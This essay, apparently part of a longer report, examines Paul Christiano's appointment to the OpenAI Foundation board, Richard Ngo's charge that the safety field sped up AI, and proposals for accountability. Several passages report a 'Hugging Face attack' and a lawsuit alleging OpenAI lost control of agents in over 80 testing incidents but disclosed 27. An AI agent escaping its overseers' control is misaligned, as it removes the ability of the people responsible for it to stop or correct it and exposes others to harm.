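Christiano's assessment of RLHF came out in January 2023, more than a year before OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements became public in 2024. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post written after that, estimated that over 500 people might have signed such agreements. Only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from theirs. The post named Christiano, by then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, among several people in influential positions who might be bound. He answered publicly more than two years later.

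OpenAI had probably freed him to speak long before that. The journalist Kelsey Piper was confident that the company had widely withdrawn the agreements, and she knew of almost nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received its email about this. But Christiano was presumably still bound when he wrote about RLHF in 2023. Readers should have known that he had promised not to criticise the company where he did the work, though this doesn't make his assessment wrong, and he was hard on himself in it.

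A critical analysis of the standard agreement described it as a lifelong, secret promise that OpenAI could enforce by making a former employee's shares worthless. Christiano disagreed with that analysis on legal and practical grounds. He said he had no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and has none now. This removes an obvious financial conflict from both jobs, but it leaves open whether he held shares in the three years before he joined the government, when he published his assessment.

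### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote the critical history of alignment research, said he was sad and disappointed by the appointment. He argued that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with less integrity. He thinks the most important lesson of the past decade is how AI companies captured so much of AI safety, and that nobody can learn it without talking honestly about those companies. In his view, joining the board committed Christiano to not talking honestly about them.

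Ngo also resigned his membership of Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. Christiano does not run it, but Ngo believes Christiano's ideas have influenced its strategy more than anyone else's.

Another forum user doubted that Christiano was still so influential. The user's impression was that Christiano had largely stopped commenting on LessWrong and in Constellation's online discussions when he joined the government. The user thought that since Christiano had already given up his public voice once, he might as well use his private influence at OpenAI too. It seemed reasonable to this user for some thoughtful people to work inside powerful institutions and speak less freely, while others stayed independent. Someone replied by asking why everybody accepted that a person had to choose between the two, and added that he often wondered what Christiano thought of new developments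 and could not find a good substitute for his views.

Christiano's statement already gives some evidence of how much he will hold back. He told readers that being a director had softened his tone. One commenter mocked this, given the seriousness of recent events. Another found even the softened statement stark compared with his earlier writing. He still said that the industry is on course for an unacceptable risk of killing most people, which few directors say on joining a board, so Ngo's prediction of silence was too strong. But Christiano's bluntest sentences are about the industry as a whole, and he avoided judging OpenAI's own practices, the subject Ngo cares about most.

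The disagreement can be put in numbers. Suppose a third of Christiano's 15% risk comes from OpenAI and his presence cuts that part by 2%. The benefit is then:

15% × 1/3 × 2% = 0.1 percentage points

If Christiano's reputation also reassured regulators and the public enough to raise the risk from the whole industry by 1%, that would add 15% × 1% = 0.15 percentage points of risk, and his joining would do net harm. Nobody knows the real values, but a small effect on trust in AI companies could outweigh a larger effect inside the boardroom. He did not discuss that possibility in his statement.

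### The first tests

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the defendants include both the company and the Foundation. The attack happened before Christiano joined, so the suit provides little evidence about his work. It may well make him more guarded, since lawyers usually advise directors to say little about a pending case.

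Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is true, outsiders could see only about a third of the behaviour Christiano wants them to judge the company by. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson calls the company's response to the attack transparent and complains that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

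The same day, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

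This is a real step towards Christiano's standard. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they have less access than Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz had understood that promise to mean the same access as employees.

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety and alignment staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A week later, they wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The three denied being the source of a leak to the press and said they had acted within the working norms of the time. They warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

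They have told one side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have had reasons they left out. The warning still deserves an answer from the committee, because part-time directors without their own staff need employees who will tell them when something is wrong.

### Christiano's account so far

The disclosure on the day of the appointment was good. The Foundation published the recusals, and Christiano clearly answered questions about his agreement and his shares. But earlier disclosure was incomplete, since he could have mentioned the agreement years before and did so only after a stranger asked.

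Christiano has described the danger from AI, including from OpenAI, more bluntly than Open Philanthropy did in 2017, but he has been less specific about his own role. In the statement he lists things developers could do, such as slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about risks, but does not say which of these he expects to bring about, what harm his joining might do or what would make him resign. That will make it hard to tell in three years whether he achieved what he hoped by joining.

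It is too early to expect results. The yearly report that the attorneys general require from the company would be a good place to publish some of them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use it to explain when and how the committee has delayed models. It could describe what the committee did without revealing each director's part. Karnofsky's work on OpenAI's board has remained private, and Christiano's may too.

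His explanation of why he kept quiet about the agreement goes some way towards meeting the fourth part of the yardstick, since he treated the silence as something that needed explaining. His recusals change how he does his government job and protect the government's evaluations from his tie to OpenAI, but they don't affect how frankly he will speak about the company.

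## Whether the safety field sped up AI

Richard Ngo's objection to Christiano's appointment is part of a broader criticism of the field they both worked in. He says the alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and in *What just happened?* he argues that it did the reverse. In his view, its researchers did much of the work that let OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic race towards AGI, and they called so much of it safety work that "alignment research" lost most of its meaning. If he is right, the grants, jobs and papers in the earlier cases were part of one large failure.

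### A charge about trust

Ngo does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, because judging that would take predictions on a scale he doesn't think he can make reliably. He uses "pessimization" to describe people's tendency to bring about the opposite of their stated goals. But he is confident that people who tend to do this "can't be trusted with great power", and that neither can a community that fails to hold them to account.

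He blames two weaknesses. Individuals can nearly always find some scenario in which a tempting project does good, because nobody can check what would have happened without it. And the community was too afraid of powerful people to point out when a colleague's reasoning looked self-serving. He includes himself. While writing his history, he found that he had voted strongly against an old forum post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

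Many of the people Ngo criticises never promised to avoid all acceleration, which they saw as a harm that other benefits could outweigh. One reader pointed out that Ngo can't show that this reasoning failed by its own standards without comparing the harm with the benefits. Ngo replied that he couldn't make that comparison because the defence rests on counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate, and that this difficulty makes it easy for people to use the defence to deceive themselves. The same difficulty is an equally good reason to distrust confident defenders of the field and anyone who is sure that it did harm.

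### "If it's going to happen anyway"

In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They announced OpenAI that December. Ngo calls this kind of reasoning "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people contribute a great deal to an outcome after deciding it is so certain that their own contribution hardly matters.

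Dario Amodei gave the journalist Karen Hao a gentler version, which Ngo quotes from her book *Empire of AI*. Amodei said that nobody knew what AGI would look like, so OpenAI looked for systems that posed some of the same difficulties, hoping that practice on them would prepare it for the "bigger leagues". Hao comments that this makes sense only if AGI is coming regardless.

The argument doesn't show that a system like ChatGPT would have been built in 2022, or that three companies would have been racing by then, even if someone would eventually have built one whatever the safety community did. Ngo compares people who reason this way to an investor who believes the market is in a bubble but plans to buy now and sell before the crash. Other investors have the same plan, and each of them makes the bubble bigger by buying.

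One reader doubted that Altman had made a reasoning mistake and thought he had simply seen a chance to gain power. If so, the talk of inevitability was a pretext, and better arguments would not have stopped him. But he still needed to recruit people who believed it.

### Could the field have done better?

Another reader suggested a simpler explanation to Ngo, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI systems were weak. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check), largely agrees. He wrote in the comments on *What just happened?* that progress in alignment was bound to speed up commercial use because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults.

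*Safetywashing*, a paper on safety benchmarks, reported that scores on about half of the benchmarks tested were highly correlated with models' general capabilities, including benchmarks for how well a model matches human preferences. A company could improve its scores on these tests by training a more capable model. The other half suggests that researchers could have chosen problems that were easier to separate from capabilities. This is only indirect evidence about whether safety work sped up AI, since a correlation between scores does not show that work on one kind of problem speeds up the other. The result may also be out of date, and a reader asked whether there were figures for models from 2025 and 2026.

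The second part of this explanation is that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race to build it. The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI supports this. If so, the harm is harder to condemn, because the field could hardly have prepared anyone for the danger without mentioning it. But this explains the actions of the companies' founders better than those of their safety staff. Irving, for example, already took the danger seriously when he urged DeepMind to build large language models, so he was not drawn into the race by accident.

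Perhaps no realistic strategy would have produced much more alignment progress for each advance in capabilities, but that depends on which alternative the field's record is compared with. One reader, who accepted much of Ngo's criticism, thought it implausible that the field had left alignment further behind at each level of capability than if it had never existed. But he thought it had plausibly done worse than if its members had refused to work on capabilities. He expected that there would then have been many more organisations like Redwood and METR.

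Invented numbers make the distinction clearer. Suppose that, on reaching today's capabilities, the world would have had 10 units of alignment knowledge without a safety field and 50 with a field that stayed out of capabilities work, and that it actually has 30. The field then tripled the world's alignment knowledge but added 20 units less than it could have. It would have done the reverse of what it planned only if the actual figure were below 10, and Ngo has not shown that. His evidence fits the milder claim that the field gave up a good deal of what it could have achieved.

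Even the milder claim depends on whether refusing was feasible. Independent groups would have had less money and less access to the most capable models. But Redwood and METR do respected work as independent groups, so the alternative was at least possible.

### Would the companies have been worse?

A further reply is that others would have built the technology with less care. One reader imagined that everyone worried about AI had avoided capabilities work for the past fifteen years. In that scenario, Google Brain, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on, but more slowly. No chief executive would have warned about extinction, and campaigners would have approached politicians as complete outsiders.

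A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff provides some support for this. That person recalls that from 2018 the company guided researchers who faced questions about existential risk to dismiss it as alarmism from science fiction. Changing this took months of lobbying inside the company, and the arrival of people like Irving helped. Safety-minded employees therefore changed what DeepMind was willing to say in public, but this doesn't show whether they made its models safer. It is discouraging that a company founded by people who feared AGI needed so much persuading.

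Raemon, who had asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI's jobs, questioned the value of getting careful people to the frontier early. Raemon argued that companies will fix alignment problems that hurt their products anyway. Something like the Hugging Face attack would happen eventually, and people would have about as long to respond whenever it came, but without the acceleration they would have had more years beforehand to study problems with no commercial value. Someone objected that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix but not obvious enough for the world to stop and deal with it. That is true, and it means the time after a warning may be too short on either schedule, but it doesn't show that reaching the frontier sooner helps.

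A careful company that aims to lead the industry may also have to choose between acting carefully and gaining the influence that was supposed to justify its existence. Anthropic held Claude back, as its supporters had wanted, and OpenAI got the audience with ChatGPT. One reader thought that if Anthropic had released Claude first, his grandmother would now be using it and Anthropic would have far more influence over politicians.

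Wei Dai objected more broadly that Ngo underrates how bad people in general are at strategy. He cited MIRI, among other examples, which for years had planned to build a self-improving friendly AI itself with a very small team. Others disputed how well this still described MIRI's plans by 2016. Ngo answered that MIRI's first step was to understand how agents work, so when the research fell short, it left the world roughly as it was. Training ever larger models, by contrast, affected the world whether or not the theory behind it was sound. This is a good distinction, although it leaves out MIRI's part in introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel. If Wei Dai is right, the companies' mistakes are less surprising, but that doesn't excuse them.

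Ngo is least convincing about motives. He thinks people mostly found reasons for what they already wanted to do, but his evidence is largely his own memory and how well their arguments suited them. One critic replied that ordinary disagreement explains just as much. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment work has an honest reason to worry less about making them more capable. Another reader suggested that many safety researchers liked AI. They came from a movement that hoped superintelligence would cure death, and new capabilities still excited them even after they had recognised the danger. This would explain a lot of careless acceleration without anyone deceiving themselves about the consequences.

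### Critics who reject the goal

Some critics outside the field object to the aim of building AGI, so it hardly matters to them whether alignment kept pace. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics research team, has argued that developers should build systems for defined purposes that can be properly tested, instead of pursuing a machine that does everything. One of Ngo's readers remarked that AI ethics researchers tend to dislike AI and that nobody sees them accidentally advancing capabilities, which fits the suggestion that enthusiasm for AI was part of the problem.

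Hao agrees with Ngo about much of the history. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*, she writes that many of OpenAI's commercial successes, including code generation, RLHF and its work on scaling laws, began as safety projects. She also reports that AI safety funding linked to effective altruism exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. At the same time, she writes, online forums encouraged people to join OpenAI and DeepMind to influence them.

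Hao interprets these events very differently from Ngo, who sees a worthwhile plan that its own followers undermined. She sees two factions, the "Doomers" who fear AGI and the "Boomers" who can't wait for it, that both treat AGI as inevitable and claim the moral authority to control its development themselves. On her account, even if safety researchers had been more careful, they would still have been a small group deciding for everyone else.

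AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the social effects of automated systems, makes the political objection in more detail in Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They argue that people who assume AGI is coming treat it as a fixed limit on policy, when they should treat it as one possible outcome that governments can promote or prevent. Ngo makes a similar complaint about inevitability against researchers who took jobs at AI companies, but Müller and Spielkamp direct theirs at anyone who lets the assumption set the public agenda.

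They also object to the mathematics. If ten trillion future people are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save an expected ten million lives. Such a calculation can outweigh almost any present harm, but its probabilities are usually opinions, since nobody has observed repeated extinctions from which to measure them. This criticism applies well to tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous futures, but it is much weaker against someone like Christiano, whose figure of a 15% risk over three years would be alarming even if only people alive today counted.

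Müller and Spielkamp add that worrying about distant catastrophe suits the companies, which can look responsible by funding safety research while avoiding responsibility for what their products do now. They argue that such catastrophes pose no near-term threat to profits. The Hugging Face attack complicates their argument because it makes present harms harder to separate from speculative ones. It was the kind of loss of control that safety researchers had warned about, and it did immediate damage and led to a lawsuit against OpenAI.

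A funder could satisfy Ngo by admitting how much it sped up AI and explaining where its reasoning went wrong. Müller and Spielkamp would still ask why a few donors and researchers were making such decisions when parliaments, workers and affected communities had so little say.

### How much evidence there is

The published guesses about the speed-up range from days to years, partly because they count different things.

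| Source of the guess | What it covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| A defender of the 2017 grant | People with effective altruist motives at OpenAI | 6 months to 3 years |
| A reader of *What just happened?* | The AI safety community | 2–4 years at most |
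| A commenter on the Lightcone closure | The wider community around the offices | About 5 years |

The two guesses about whole communities are the most relevant here but the least well supported, because neither came with a calculation. Three kinds of evidence could improve on them.

Funding shares are the easiest figures to find. Open Philanthropy supplied about 23% of all donations to OpenAI's nonprofit, and FTX supplied 71% of Anthropic's first two funding rounds. These shares help show how much work the money paid for, but not whether someone else would have paid, which is the part of the speed-up formula that people dispute.

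The dates of rival projects are only limited evidence of whether the safety field sped up AI. If companies with few ties to the field independently reached the same point at about the same time, the field probably made little difference. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Meta's best model was only one point behind Anthropic's in July 2024. A year later, Elon Musk's company xAI drew level with OpenAI's o3. But both companies were following a path that OpenAI had already shown to work. Their dates therefore show how fast a rich company can catch up, but are little help in judging when it would have started on its own. xAI is an especially poor test because Musk's interest in AI owes so much to warnings about it.

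Events before ChatGPT are therefore more informative. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, recalls that the only language research he knew of there in 2018 and 2019 took place in game-like simulations. Hardly anyone except Shane Legg seemed to take seriously the idea that scaling existing methods could soon lead to AGI. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, writes that Irving's arrival from OpenAI "tipped the balance". Irving knew that OpenAI had built unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues about them, but he told them that they needed to do better.

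This is some of the best evidence for Ngo's thesis, because it connects a particular safety researcher to a company's change of direction. Mallaby writes as a historian and has no obvious stake in the dispute. He also calls the scaling that Amodei and Irving favoured the "starting gun" of the race, although he leans towards thinking that some race was inevitable. The two views are compatible, because the scaling could have changed when an inevitable race began. But Mallaby doesn't estimate how long DeepMind would otherwise have waited, and Christiano denies having supported the scaling, contrary to Mallaby's account.

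Hao goes further than Mallaby. In a passage that Ngo quotes, she writes that OpenAI's rise was "the opposite of inevitable" and that the race could not have begun anywhere else. Ngo objects that she overlooks how quickly computing was getting cheaper, and he is probably right. Another company could have afforded the same experiment some years later. Her argument better supports the claim that the technology would have arrived later without OpenAI than the claim that it would never have arrived.

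Researchers' testimony, the third kind, can fill some of these gaps, but even candid researchers may not know what would have happened if they had acted differently. One researcher who has worked at OpenAI had pressed EleutherAI, an open research group, not to publicise the technique of having a model write out its reasoning, which Janus also kept quiet. He now can't tell whether that made any difference, and isn't sure he would do it again.

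Internal records from before 2022 would help more than further recollections. Google and Meta could show what they had planned to spend on language models before ChatGPT, and OpenAI could show which projects depended on people who had joined for safety reasons. Until these records are public, the most reasonable guess seems to be that the safety field sped up AI by between several months and a few years in total. Several separate contributions probably add up to more than the few days that Christiano attributes to himself, but a much larger speed-up is hard to believe given cheaper computing and the wealth of the largest technology companies.

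### Stating beliefs in advance

In *What just happened?*, Ngo proposes a remedy that does not depend on settling the number. People making important decisions about AI would publish their cruxes, meaning the beliefs on which those decisions rest. They would also say if one of those beliefs turned out to be false or if they had come to rely on different ones.

A researcher joining Anthropic in 2024 could, for example, have written that they were joining because the company had promised to pause if its safety measures were inadequate. When Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, everyone would have known that the researcher owed them an explanation. The researcher might have had a good reason to stay, but could not have gradually adopted a new justification without anyone noticing. Ngo similarly argues that if Amodei had published his intention not to advance the frontier, his employees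 and supporters could have responded when he abandoned it.

Marks came close to following this norm in the comments. He accepted that his strategy was much the same as Christiano's had been, and that he should change course if Christiano's had made things worse. He was not yet convinced that it had, but he listed what he thought Ngo's argument lacked, so readers know which evidence ought to change his mind.

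Ngo wants such statements to come from individuals rather than groups. He also suggests that people make decisions as if they were choosing for many others in a similar position, which would address the problem of the ten funders who each take credit for only a small part of what they do together. He would treat any defence that relies on hard-to-check counterfactuals as rationalisation unless the person has shown unusual integrity, for instance by publicly criticising an employer. One reader thought this would demand too much conformity and rule out many strategies that might work. The objection is strong, because nearly every decision to fund or join anything depends on a guess about what would happen otherwise.

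### The case for institutional review

Ngo rejects any central process for judging what people did, because he thinks no existing institution is reliable enough. He would rather have individuals demand honest conversations, judge how sincere the answers are, and use that to decide whom to fund or work for.

Ngo's own experience is the best argument against relying on this. He writes that Altman's voice and manner seem so sincere that people explain away the discrepancies. Ngo worked at OpenAI and accepted Altman's claims until he heard about the plans for new chip factories. A donor or job applicant with much less information is unlikely to judge better. Public candour can also be rewarded. One reader told Ngo that his criticism of the field had probably won him more respect than he had at OpenAI, so he too might be following incentives.

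Jan Kulveit, the ACS researcher who warned that people talk themselves out of restraint that requires sacrifice, thinks he knows only tens of people who can sensibly resist this. Another reader concluded that the field needs institutions that make it easier to stay honest. Ngo replied that a small group with high standards could grow quickly and work out later how to expand healthily. But the early rationalists were also a small group with high standards, and Ngo's history is largely about what happened as their movement grew.

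A review could also uncover things that individuals don't know or can't disclose. A reviewer with access to documents could ask Coefficient Giving, OpenAI and Anthropic the same questions, check their answers against records from the time, and add up contributions that each participant sees only in part. Confidentiality would still limit what the reviewer could publish, but a summary by someone who had seen the board papers would be better evidence than a former director's assurance.

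An independent reviewer is hard to find because many of the people who understand the subject work for organisations that depend on Coefficient or hope for donations from Anthropic's shareholders. One reader imagined merging METR, Redwood, MATS, Epoch and several others under a single head, partly so that people would stop waiting for someone else to take charge. The merger would give the field a leader who could answer for it, but many potential reviewers would then work for the same organisation as the people they might need to criticise.

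Müller and Spielkamp offer a different model. AlgorithmWatch develops tools for assessing how an AI system may affect people's basic rights. The tools use a fixed method, draw on contributions from a range of people and include an open statement of what the method can't measure. Before making a large grant to an AI company, a funder could commission a similar assessment of how the grant might speed up AI development, as well as its hoped-for safety benefit. To be credible, the assessors would need money from outside the AI safety field and the right to publish without the funder's approval.

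Individual statements would make such a review much easier, because they would give the reviewer something definite to check. They also take almost no effort to write. Christiano could still publish a statement of what would make him leave the OpenAI Foundation's board, and whoever reviews his time there could start with that.
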